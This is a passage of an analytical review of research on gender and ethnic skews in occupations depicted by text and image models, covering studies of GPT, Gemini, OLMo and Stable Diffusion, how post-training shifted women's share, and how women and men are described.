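The paper's regression tables conflict on whether the models overrepresent or underrepresent women. The table that pools all four models puts women 6.1 percentage points below their real share at the median occupation, which is about 36% female. The table for individual models puts them above their real share for three of the four. A simple average of the four shifts is about +5 points, and an average weighted by number of profiles is also positive. The paper's text also describes women as modestly overrepresented.

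The published coefficients do produce −6.1, so the minus sign is not a misprint. It more likely comes from the robust regression used for the main results. That method gives unusual occupations less weight, and Gemini's most unusual occupations include the male jobs that it filled with women. The appendix also gives coefficients from an ordinary regression, and converting those to percentage points changes Gemini's result from a shortfall to a small surplus.

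| Model | Shift in women's share, main fit | Shift, ordinary fit | Slope coefficient, main fit | Slope coefficient, ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | about +11 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 | about +1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-medium | +6.9 | about +10 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 | about +10 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

The pooled figure is therefore poor evidence that these models underrepresent women. The claim that they overrepresent women is also uncertain, because all four shifts in the ordinary fit are less than two standard errors from zero. The typical level is hard to estimate from only 41 occupations, most of which the models assign almost entirely to one gender.

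The evidence that models exaggerate the differences between jobs is firmer. The slope coefficients measure how quickly a model's log-odds of choosing a woman rise with women's real share of an occupation. A model that copied the workforce would score roughly 5. GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek score about twice that, even in the ordinary fit. Gemini scores close to 5, so it didn't clearly widen or narrow the differences.

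The paper also expresses each slope as a deviation from parity, and by that measure the exaggeration looks slight, at +0.05 for Gemini and between +0.17 and +0.19 for the others. These numbers are consistent with an average slope in plain percentages, which cannot rise much further once a model makes the most male-dominated jobs entirely male and the most female-dominated jobs entirely female.

### When a low slope means near-erasure

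For Black workers, the pooled slope was 0.89 *below* parity, so a ten-point increase in their real share of an occupation went with an increase of only about one point in the profiles. This appears on the chart as stereotype reduction, and a reader who saw only the slope might conclude that the models had spread Black workers evenly across jobs.

At the median occupation, Black workers' share was about 11% in the workforce and about 0.3% in the fitted output. The slope doesn't capture this gap, because it would be zero whether a model made every occupation 12% Black or left Black people out of every occupation. These models came much closer to leaving them out, except in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

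On the log-odds scale, the same data look like exaggeration. The pooled coefficient for Black workers is about 21, while a copy of the workforce would give roughly 10. The coefficient is this high because a rise from almost nothing to a few per cent is a large change in odds. A slope for a small group is therefore hard to interpret without the level and the scale.

The average is misleading for Asian workers because a few occupations raise it sharply. Across all occupations and models, their share was on average 12 points higher than in the real workforce, but at the median occupation GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek put it 3 to 4 points too low. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points on average and by 48 points among housekeepers.

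White workers had the largest shortfall, 31 percentage points on average, but differences in categorization inflate it. The race and ethnicity columns in the US statistics overlap, so one worker can be counted in more than one, whereas the models gave fewer than 1% of their characters more than one label. Among cooks, the overlap is about 33% of the real workforce, so a model could match the real cooks exactly and still appear to be missing many White cooks.

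Gemini's profiles were nearly as ethnically varied as the workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 against 1.32. But the mix of groups was different. At the median occupation, Gemini's share of White profiles was 44 percentage points below the workforce's, the largest shortfall of the four models. It also made 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic.

All of these results come from one prompt at default settings. Van der Linden and colleagues could not test other wordings on every model, because the providers have since withdrawn some versions.

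### Other requests give other patterns

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, a persona audit from February 2026, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost told 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and left the occupations open. They collected 10,000 profiles from each model: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and three Mistral models. They then grouped the jobs into broad fields and measured how strongly gender was associated with field, on a scale where 0 means no association and anything above 1 counts as very high.

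The association did not weaken steadily in newer models. It was 0.995 for GPT-3.5, fell to 0.803 for GPT-4, then rose to 0.939 for GPT-4o, 0.998 for GPT-4.1 and 1.066 for GPT-5. The smallest version of GPT-5 had the lowest score of all, 0.779. For ethnicity and occupation, GPT-5 scored 1.368, the highest of the 12 models, compared with 0.796 for GPT-4o.

These scores show that the models still sorted people by gender even when the prompt asked for diversity. Cao and colleagues did not compare the results with labour statistics, so we cannot tell whether the sorting was stronger or weaker than in real life. The broad fields may also hide some of the sorting. Nurses and doctors both count as healthcare, so a model could make all its nurses women and all its doctors men without affecting the score.

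Models do not always produce a surplus of women, either. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked models for scripts, podcasts and other media about a person from a named country doing one of 12 jobs or ten household tasks. They tested GPT-5.1, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and three models adapted for India, Kenya and Nigeria. For comparison, they surveyed 695 people in those countries and the United States about who usually does each task.

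When asked directly who does this work, the five general-purpose models gave answers that averaged 44% male and broadly matched the survey. In the media they generated, men's share was 66%. For cooks, it rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the generated media. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, the change from answers to media was small in English and much larger in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, though not in Hausa.

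Kazemi and colleagues say their results differ from those in Chen and colleagues' stories because their prompts fixed the role, nationality and language, and because the two studies identified gender differently. They cite van der Linden and colleagues once as evidence that models show too many women and once as consistent with a shift towards men, so the conflict in that paper's tables may already be causing confusion.

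Image generators skew even more towards men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium). Software classified 76.4% of the people as men. Women's share averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below the workforce figure, depending on the version.

The image models erred in the opposite direction from the text models, showing too few women. Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures of workers in ten female-dominated jobs. Women make up 82% of real social workers but 22% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The shortfall of women was largest in Stable Diffusion XL and smallest in its successor, 3 Medium. But 98% of the newest version's pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

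In a small comparison covering the five most stereotyped occupations, with 20 pictures of each, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men in 68.5% of pictures, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports a similar skew toward men in Midjourney, another image generator, which depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Seven of the 11 are mostly female in US statistics, one (newscaster) is mostly male, and three have no published figure.

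### How far the evidence reaches into 2026

The most recent occupational audit of a named text model is the October 2026 study by Gadhia and colleagues of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The model produced a surplus of women, with a very wide gap between jobs. The odds that a secretary was a woman were more than 1,200 times the odds for a carpenter, compared with about 480 times in the 2019 US workforce. The study combined several versions of the model, and its software mislabelled some characters, but mislabelling would normally shrink such a gap.

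In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33% of real chief executives. The percentages are rough because the samples were small, but every model's share of women was far above the real one.

The study with the newest models tests gender stereotypes outside of jobs. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They counted how often the answer went against the stereotype. The score includes a few control phrases that state the writer's gender.

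| Model | Feminine phrases given to the other gender | Masculine phrases given to the other gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% |

Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot, like GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference between masculine and feminine phrases. A model can show no such difference and still stereotype. GPT-5.5 followed the stereotype about nine times in ten for both genders, so it strongly associated gender with interests but had almost no overall preference for girls or boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro often attributed a feminine phrase to a boy but almost never attributed a masculine one to a girl, so it leaned towards boys. Earlier Gemini models had leaned towards women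 in stories about work, so a finding about one version or task is a poor guide to another.

No audit of occupational stereotypes in GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so anyone judging one of those models will need to test it directly.

### Sorting the findings

Most of the models fit more than one category because they treated different jobs and groups differently, so it works better to sort the findings than the models.

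| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Narrowed | Pilots in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL: 12–20% women, against 9% in the workforce. Librarians in one Stable Diffusion version: 67% women, against 84% (Gupta and Brown) |
| Roughly unchanged | Gemini 2.5's slope for gender, and its overall variety of ethnic groups (van der Linden and colleagues) |
| Exaggerated | Most jobs in GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium (van der Linden and colleagues). Farmers and butchers in Claude 3 Opus (Mirza and colleagues). Scientists in Stable Diffusion: 1–18% women, against 48% (Gupta and Brown) |
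| Overshot | Chefs in all four persona models, and software developers in Gemini 2.5 (van der Linden and colleagues). Chief executives in six frontier models (Zheng and colleagues). Social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, from mostly female to mostly male (Gupta and Brown) |

The clearest examples of a narrowed skew come from image models. Some text models must also have narrowed the skew for particular jobs, since women's share rose almost everywhere in Chen and colleagues' stories, but the published averages do not show which jobs. A developer who announces that a model's skews have narrowed should therefore publish the result for each job.

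The average distance from equal shares can also shrink when a model overshoots. Gemini 2.5 raised the share of women among engineers from 15% to 78%, seven points closer to an even split, and among software developers from 20% to 85%, five points further away. Averaged over the two jobs, the skew narrowed by one point, although both jobs went from mostly male to mostly female.

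## Testing whether a model corrects its training data

To find out whether a model corrects its training data, researchers have to compare its output with that data. The Allen Institute for AI made this possible with its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model, describes its training data, a published collection of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) called Dolma.

In two studies of occupational skews across this family of models, post-training raised women's share of most occupations, but the manual trades stayed mostly male.

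### OLMo 7B and the text it learned from

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) first measured gender skew in the training text. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

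Thaler and colleagues then tested three versions of OLMo 7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training on example requests and answers), and the final version, which was also trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each version answered 23 prompts per occupation 50 times, under four settings for word selection, producing just over a million responses. The researchers discarded any response that mentioned both genders or neither.

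They measured severity as the total variation distance from equal shares. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 75% to 25%.

| | Training text | Base model | After fine-tuning | Final model | Change in women's share, text to final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 | +27.1 points |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 | +10.0 |
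| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +27.2 |
| Computer and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 | +51.8 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 | +33.9 |

The base model exaggerated the skew in its training text, averaging 0.35 against the text's 0.25. Fine-tuning brought the average slightly below the text's level, and the last stage returned it to 0.25. The average occupation therefore ended up no closer to equality than it was in the training text, though the fall from 0.35 to 0.25 might look like a correction to someone who compared only the base and final models.

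The average also combines very different changes. Protective service, which includes police officers and firefighters, went from mostly male to an even split. Healthcare support, which contains only two of the 220 job titles (caretaker and support worker), was close to even in the text and the base model but roughly 85% women in the final model. The life and social sciences went from about 26% women in the text to about 78% in the final model, so they ended further from an even split than they started, in the opposite direction.

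The sector scores are only a rough guide. For the base model they average about 0.26, below the 0.35 given for all occupations. That could happen if male-leaning and female-leaning jobs within a sector cancel out.

Women's average share at each stage can be roughly estimated from the published figures. In the training text, the average distance from an even split was 0.25 and only 28 occupations leaned female, so women's average share must have been between 25% and 34%. Adding the average changes that Thaler and colleagues report gives 17–25% for the base model, 36–44% after fine-tuning and 52–61% for the final model. The final model therefore wrote about women and men in fairly similar numbers overall, but its average occupation was still split 75% to 25%.

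### What the amplification score measures

Thaler and colleagues also report an "amplification" score, which is easy to misread. For each occupation, they subtracted women's share in the training text from women's share in the outputs, then averaged the differences. The average was −8.5 points for the base model, +10.5 after fine-tuning and +27.1 for the final model. Thaler and colleagues define a positive score as amplified bias and a negative score as reduced bias.

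The score measures the change in women's share, not movement toward equality. A model that moved an occupation from 20% to 50% women would score +30, and so would one that moved an occupation from 50% to 80%. The base model gets a negative score because it made male-dominated jobs more male. The paper's discussion correctly describes this as amplifying the bias, which contradicts the definition.

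The increase in women's share was also uneven. Going by the sector figures, between the training text and the final model, the odds of a woman rose about tenfold in the life and social sciences but only doubled in construction. Post-training therefore widened the gap between the sciences and construction.

### Different prompts for different versions

Thaler and colleagues could not give all three versions the same prompts, because the base model does not reliably follow instructions. They gave it openings to complete, such as "The [occupation] works" and "On a typical day, the [occupation]". They asked the other two versions, for example, to describe a specific person who does the job or a candidate who would suit it. A request for a profile may produce more women than an unfinished sentence, so the rise of about 19 points between the base model and the fine-tuned one could partly reflect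 the wording.

The fine-tuned and final versions received identical prompts, so comparing them avoids this problem. Women's share was another 16.6 points higher in the final version, which is good evidence that the last stage of training raised it.

The training text and the outputs are harder to compare. In Dolma, the researchers counted individual words, so "The nurse handed him the form" links nurses with men. In the outputs, they counted whole responses and discarded the mixed ones. This difference in counting may explain some of the base model's apparent exaggeration.

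To explain the shift, Thaler and colleagues looked at the post-training data. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male and 39% female. The model's estimated level after fine-tuning, 36–44% women, is close to that female share. In the preference data, the average imbalance toward men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones.

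The difference between the preferred and rejected answers may matter more than the male majority they share. This kind of training, called direct preference optimization, makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. If the rejected answers are more male, it can push a model towards women despite the male majority in both sets. Thaler and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not train a model on rebalanced pairs to test it.

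### Four stages of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues followed the newer OLMo 3 through four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. For each of 15 occupations, they collected 640 stories from prompts that didn't specify a gender. Half of the stories were about people with a university degree.

A regression then estimated how much each stage changed the odds that a character was a woman, compared with the base model.

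| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14–4.62 |

By the last stage, an occupation that the base model made 50% female would be about 76% female, but one that started at 1% would reach only 3%.

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Each later stage added a little, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the steady rise across stages is less certain than the overall shift. The prompts for the base model and the later versions differed less than in the study by Thaler and colleagues. All the prompts asked for a personal narrative and invited the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. The base model's prompt was a first-person statement that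 ended with the opening words of the story.

The occupations still differed widely in how often the character was a woman. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.016 times as high for a mechanic and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. A degree roughly doubled the odds, whatever the job.

These occupation figures don't show whether post-training narrowed or widened the differences between jobs. The regression gives each occupation one value for all four stages, and each stage one multiplier for all occupations, so it assumes the gaps between jobs stayed the same. The results for individual stages do support the weaker conclusion that male-dominated jobs were the least likely to go to women at every stage.

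The surplus of women was present before post-training. Before choosing their 15 occupations, Gadhia and colleagues tested the base model on 84, and it overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of them. Post-training increased the surplus, which may have brought some male-dominated jobs closer to equal shares but took the model further from the labour statistics.

### Why word counts cannot explain the shift

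The 7.7% surplus of female words in OLMo 3's main fine-tuning dataset is far too small to explain the shift toward female characters. If a model began with an even split and its odds of writing a woman rose by 7.7%, women would make up 51.9% of its characters. Fine-tuning raised the odds by 131%, which would take the same model to about 70%. Copying the dataset's mostly male mentions of the 15 occupations would have pushed the model toward male characters.

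This rules out a simple explanation, that the model reproduces the overall balance of gendered words or job mentions. The training data could still be responsible. Much of the dataset consists of mathematics, programming and other tasks that have little to do with invented people, so a relatively small number of stories and profiles could strongly influence how the model writes characters while barely changing the word totals.

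Gadhia and colleagues also examined only some of the fine-tuning data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model, they started this fine-tuning from a version they had already fine-tuned on a separate dataset to reason at length, rather than from the base model. The measured change from "base" to "fine-tuned" therefore includes the effects of both datasets, but Gadhia and colleagues counted words in only one. They also did not check the gender balance of the preference pairs.

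They also did not compare the outputs with OLMo 3's pre-training text, so their study shows how the model changed during post-training but not whether the finished model is more or less skewed than that text. Of the two studies, only the one on OLMo 7B tests this.

### When the prompt states the gender

In a second set of 9,600 stories, Gadhia and colleagues specified the character's gender, so the number of women was fixed and only the writing could vary. They measured how much the stories written from one prompt differed in content, how positive their language was, and their regard, meaning how favourably they presented the character's social standing. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much each measure varied across the stories.

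In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations (SD), and showed slightly higher regard, by 0.20 SD. Post-training reversed the difference in variety. Fine-tuning increased variety by 0.99 SD in stories about men but only 0.27 SD in stories about women. By the final stage, stories about men were still 0.84 SD more varied than in the base model, while stories about women showed no significant change in variety. Based on the sum of the regression's estimates, stories about women ended up about half an SD less varied than stories about men.

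Post-training made the tone less positive for both genders, but in the final model the drop was smaller for women (1.23 SD) than for men (1.63 SD). Regard also fell for both.

The training that gave women more of the roles also made stories about them more alike than stories about men when the prompt specified gender. This difference did not appear when the model chose the gender, so an evaluator who tests only that kind of prompt could miss it.

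Other factors influenced these measures more than gender did. A university degree raised regard by 0.54 SD, more than twice the base model's gender difference. Teachers received the highest regard and mechanics the lowest, a difference of 2.15 SD. If a model gives more teaching jobs to women and more repair jobs to men, it will on average present female characters more favourably, even if it treats women and men in the same job identically.

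### When the stereotypes form

The order of the occupations probably arises earlier in training than the level. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training, including copies of OLMo 2, the generation before OLMo 3. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, one that fit a stereotype and one that went against it, and recorded which sentence received the higher probability.

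In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. Stereotypes were stronger when the words in them appeared together more often in the training text.

Post-training changed the strength of some preferences but did not consistently weaken them. For stereotypes about professions, the average preference grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

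This is compatible with the rise in women's share, because the two tests measure different things. A model can become more likely to write about women in every job and still associate women more strongly with nursing than with carpentry. Yahia and colleagues' results therefore help explain why the stereotypes persist, but they provide little information about how many women appear in a model's stories.

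The researchers also tested the data's influence more directly by comparing 25 models that other developers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit, a discussion site, brought the gender scores closer to even on both tests used. But it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests, so a developer who removed a source to reduce one bias could not assume that other biases would also decrease.

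### Why the two base models lean in opposite directions

The older base model gave women too few roles, and the newer one gave them too many. This difference may come from the prompts as well as from better training data. In Thaler and colleagues' study, the base model continued sentences about "the carpenter", often without inventing a particular person. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, the base model had to create an individual, and the prompt mentioned gender as a detail to supply. Gao and Kreiss's experiments showed that drawing attention to gender can change a model's answers considerably.

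The two groups also identified gender differently. One counted gendered words, and the other used a second language model that could also use names. The number of occupations tested differed too, with 220 in one study and 15 in the other. Neither study gave both base models the same prompts, which would show how much of the contrast comes from the models themselves.

The training data changed between the two models. *Olmo 3* describes a stage called midtraining, between the main pre-training and post-training, which used about 100 billion tokens. About 58% of those tokens came from sources labelled as synthetic, which include text that other language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, wrote or rewrote. Another 6% or so was instruction data of the kind developers use in post-training.

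The newer "base" model had therefore already learned from text written by assistants before its own post-training began. If those assistants tended to write about women, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible but not established, since most of the synthetic text concerns mathematics, code and factual questions, and midtraining was under 2% of the total. Nobody has reported how many women appear in the synthetic text.

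### Did the developers intend a correction?

Both studies support the conclusion that post-training raised women's share. The evidence that anyone intended this is much weaker. Chen and colleagues wrote that developers "might have calibrated" their models to produce more women. Their main reason was that GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from current models in size, age and training text, and their suggestion was not based on anything a developer had said. Van der Linden and colleagues also inferred a motive when they attributed Gemini's many female engineers to diversity efforts.

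*Olmo 3* explains in detail how the developers selected the assistant's post-training data. They wanted to improve its benchmark scores, usefulness in conversation and ability to use software tools. They also wanted shorter answers, so for conversational prompts they limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one. They mention no target for the gender of characters when describing how they assembled these data. The fine-tuning set includes about 110,000 safety prompts, out of 2.15 million, which might affect how the model writes about social groups. Gadhia and colleagues did not test the effect of these prompts separately.

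The training methods described in the same report could produce a shift that nobody planned. The developers replaced answers from older models in their fine-tuning data with answers from GPT-4.1. For many of the preference pairs, they used Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model to write the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen3 model to write the rejected one. They chose the larger model for its quality, but if it also put more women in its answers than the smaller one did, preference training would have taught OLMo 3 to do the same. One company's deliberate correction could also spread to other companies' models this way.

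Whatever the cause, it did not make models favour female characters in general. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined 23,800 stories about animals by six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. The main character was female in only 513 stories and male in 9,673, and most of the others gave the animal no gender. This result would fit a correction aimed specifically at portrayals of people at work, but it would also fit training examples that happened to contain many professional women.

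Developers could settle what caused the shift by publishing their instructions to raters, or by training two copies of a model that differ only in the suspect data. The cause matters to people who rely on the model because it affects whether women's share will stay the same in later versions. If the developer set a target for that share, it will probably keep the target for the next version. If the share came from another model's answers, it could change when the developer uses a different model to write them.

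## Checking how women and men are described once their numbers change

Counting the women and men in each occupation doesn't show how the text portrays them. A model could write about equal numbers of female and male engineers but focus on obstacles in the women's stories and on engineering work in the men's. The narrow set of jobs GPT-2 gave women had already shown the risk of relying on one count. An evaluator who finds that a skew has narrowed or disappeared therefore also needs to compare how the model describes women and men in the same job.

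*More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models for how often they wrote about women and men and how they described them. The models wrote about more women than men, but they described the two differently and often in stereotyped terms.

### Who appears

The study covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked each model either to "generate a persona" of someone in a given job or to describe that person "as if you are writing a biography". The prompts did not mention gender. The researchers collected 100 texts per prompt for each of 63 occupations.

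A simple rule then assigned a gender to each text by counting pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". A text counted as being about a woman if it had more female terms than male ones, and about a man if it had more male terms. A text counted as being about a non-binary person if it contained a term related to non-binary identity and used neutral pronouns more often than male or female ones. Excluding texts that fitted no category removed about 20% of GPT-3.5's output but only 2% of Llama's. On a validation set, the rule was right more than 99.6% of the time.

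On average, women outnumbered men even in male-dominated occupations. The surplus was larger in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 than in GPT-3.5, which still generated few women in many male-dominated jobs. Plumbers, carpenters, janitors and technicians were exceptions, as women's share of these jobs changed little. In female-dominated jobs, women's share rose further above the 2024 US labour statistics. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 generated no non-binary characters, and GPT-4o mini generated none in 35 of the 63 occupations.

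The paper reports standard errors below 0.3 percentage points for these shares, which seem too small by a factor of about 14. For a share near 50% in 200 texts, the standard error should be about 3.5 points. The published values are consistent with dividing by 200 instead of by its square root. With the corrected errors, the overall surplus of women is still clear, but a difference of a few points between two models' engineers is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

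### How the study compares descriptions

To compare descriptions, the researchers needed 100 texts about women and 100 about men for each job and prompt. They left out any job in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts, which left fewer than 36 of the 63 jobs for each model. Nurses, receptionists and therapists were all excluded because every model gave them a single gender. The results therefore cover only jobs that the models had already mixed to some extent and exclude the most segregated ones.

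Within each remaining job, the researchers looked for words that distinguished the texts about women from those about men. A word counts as distinctive of women if

*z* = (ln *O*<sub>F</sub> − ln *O*<sub>M</sub>) / √(1/*f* + 1/*m*) ≥ 1.96

where *f* and *m* are the word's counts in texts about women and men, and *O*<sub>F</sub> and *O*<sub>M</sub> are the odds of drawing that word at random from each set. The method first adjusts the counts with a reference vocabulary, taken partly from the generated texts and partly from general English, so that words like "the" do not pass by accident.

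Suppose "empathy" has adjusted counts of 60 in 50,000 words about women and 30 in 50,000 words about men. Its odds are twice as high for women and *z* is about 3.1, so it passes. With counts of 6 and 3, the ratio is the same but *z* is about 1.0, so it fails. The published procedure doesn't correct for the large number of words it tests, so a few will pass by chance.

The researchers also ran prompts that stated the gender, such as a surgeon "who is a woman", and extracted the distinctive words from those texts. They then used two scores to compare the lists. The first is the average distance from each word in one list, *C*, to its nearest neighbour in another, *T*:

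CH(*C*, *T*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>c∈C</sub> min<sub>t∈T</sub> *d*(*c*, *t*)

The distance *d* between two words comes from their embeddings, and is small for words that people use in similar contexts. The other score, the Subset Representational Bias Score, is a difference between two such distances:

Δ(*C*) = CH(*C*, *F*) − CH(*C*, *M*)

*F* is the list of words from prompts that asked for a woman, and *M* is the list from prompts that asked for a man. If the words describing women in the gender-free texts lie on average 0.45 from *F* and 0.60 from *M*, the score is −0.15. A negative score means that these words are closer to *F*.

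In all three models, the scores for women and men differed by far more than chance could explain (*p* < 10<sup>−15</sup>). The models described women in much the same way whether or not a user had asked for a woman. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, the two sets of descriptions became more alike on average, and the score rose by 100% for software engineers, cooks and chefs of both genders. Mickel and colleagues interpret this as bias getting stronger. But two models from one company cannot establish a trend, and a percentage change can be large simply because the starting score is close to zero.

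Some of the gap between women and men may also come from words that merely identify gender. The researchers removed pronouns before calculating the scores, but the published word lists still contain first names such as "alice" and "nathaniel", and words such as "woman" and "male". Two lists containing women's names would resemble each other even if the model otherwise described everyone identically.

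### Which words differ

The lists for software engineers give a good idea of the contrast. These words come from prompts that stated the gender:

| More typical of women | More typical of men |
|---|---|
| resilience, perseverance, imposter, syndrome | analytical, methodical, entrepreneurial |
| empowerment, underserved, volunteering | github, databases, startup |
| accolades, doctorate, publications, algorithms | cycling, podcasts, fitness |

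When the prompt left gender open, GPT-4o mini's distinctive words for engineers included "empowered" and "young" for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men.

In an early version of the paper, the researchers sorted such words into categories by hand. Words about empathy, care, mental health, resilience and advocacy were distinctive of women in more occupations than of men. Yoga was distinctive only of women, and golf, soccer and basketball only of men. Words about the family were more often distinctive of men, which goes against the stereotype.

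In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Mickel and colleagues used software to group the words into 1,500 clusters, then examined the clusters that were at least 50% more common for one gender. This makes researchers less likely to find only the categories they expected, although people still have to decide what each cluster means. "Compassionate" and "empathetic" again appeared among the stereotypes, and "inspiration" among the potentially harmful themes.

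### Does writing about more women multiply the harm?

Mickel and colleagues argue that getting a model to write about more women without changing how it describes them may be counterproductive. If the descriptions are harmful, producing more of them spreads more harm, and does so for users who never asked for a woman. The researchers add that developers should not treat this as a reason to avoid reducing bias.

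The argument depends on which biographies the additional biographies of women replace. Suppose a model raises the number of women in 1,000 invented biographies of engineers from 200 to 600. If 30% of the biographies of women are stereotyped, the number of stereotyped biographies of women rises from 60 to 180. But the additional biographies replace 400 biographies of men, some of which would have been stereotyped too.

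| Stereotyped biographies of men | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 + 80 = 140 | 180 + 40 = 220 |
| 30% | 60 + 240 = 300 | 180 + 120 = 300 |

The total number of stereotyped portraits rises only if women's portraits are stereotyped more often than the men's portraits they replace. *More of the Same* does not measure either rate. Its test finds words that are relatively more common for one gender, so if words about care are distinctive of female engineers, their relative absence is just as distinctive of the men.

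In many jobs, the stereotype of women seems to do more harm than the stereotype of men. For example, "analytical" helps a man who wants to be an engineer more than "compassionate" helps a woman who wants the same job. This difference would justify giving the women's portraits more weight. But the same change also raises the number of women engineers portrayed without the stereotype from 140 to 420. Whether those 280 additional portraits outweigh the 120 additional stereotyped ones depends on how readers respond to them, which the study did not test.

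The argument is more persuasive when nearly every portrait is demeaning. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude cast characters called Juan as struggling students 1,380 times and as a star student once. Adding more Juans to those stories would make Latino students more visible, but almost always as struggling students. The argument is also persuasive for jobs that women already dominate, because adding more female receptionists repeats the same descriptions without challenging any belief about who does the job.

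For female engineers with doctorates and awards, the evidence supports the criticism that a fairer count of women and men leaves part of the stereotype in place. It does not support the broader conclusion that readers were better off when the model wrote about fewer such women.

### Are all the differences harmful?

Mickel and colleagues advise interpreting their scores in context and do not claim that every difference does harm. Even so, some of their categories make it hard to describe a woman without using words they count as stereotypes. These include words about care, but also words about academic success and excellence, which they say support the myth that individual effort is enough to overcome unfair institutions. A reader who does not share that social theory may see "accolades" and "doctorate" as praise.

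"Resilience" and "barriers" are harder to classify, because many women in engineering have faced discrimination and a biography that mentions it may be accurate. But if most female engineers in a model's output are pioneers who overcame prejudice, while the men simply build software, the output still presents a woman in the job as an exception. This pattern is only visible across many biographies, which is a good reason to test large sets of texts.

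One way to tell which differences are harmful is to ask people. *StereoTales* (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models and found 1,580 statistical associations between characters' attributes. People then rated how harmful the associations were, and the study counted one as harmful only if its median rating was at least 4. This method can miss harms that most raters overlook, but it does not treat statistical significance as evidence of harm.

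Another way is to look for consequences. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models rate candidates for jobs whose advertisements used either agentic language, such as words about ambition and competitiveness, or communal language, such as words about warmth and cooperation. Women's average score was 6.72 out of 10 with agentic advertisements and 7.53 with communal ones, while men's scores did not change. This shows that gender-coded wording can affect a decision when another model reads it. However, the experiment varied the advertisements and not the descriptions of the candidates, so it does not show that a biography calling a woman "empathetic" would make her less likely to get a job.

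### Beyond individual words

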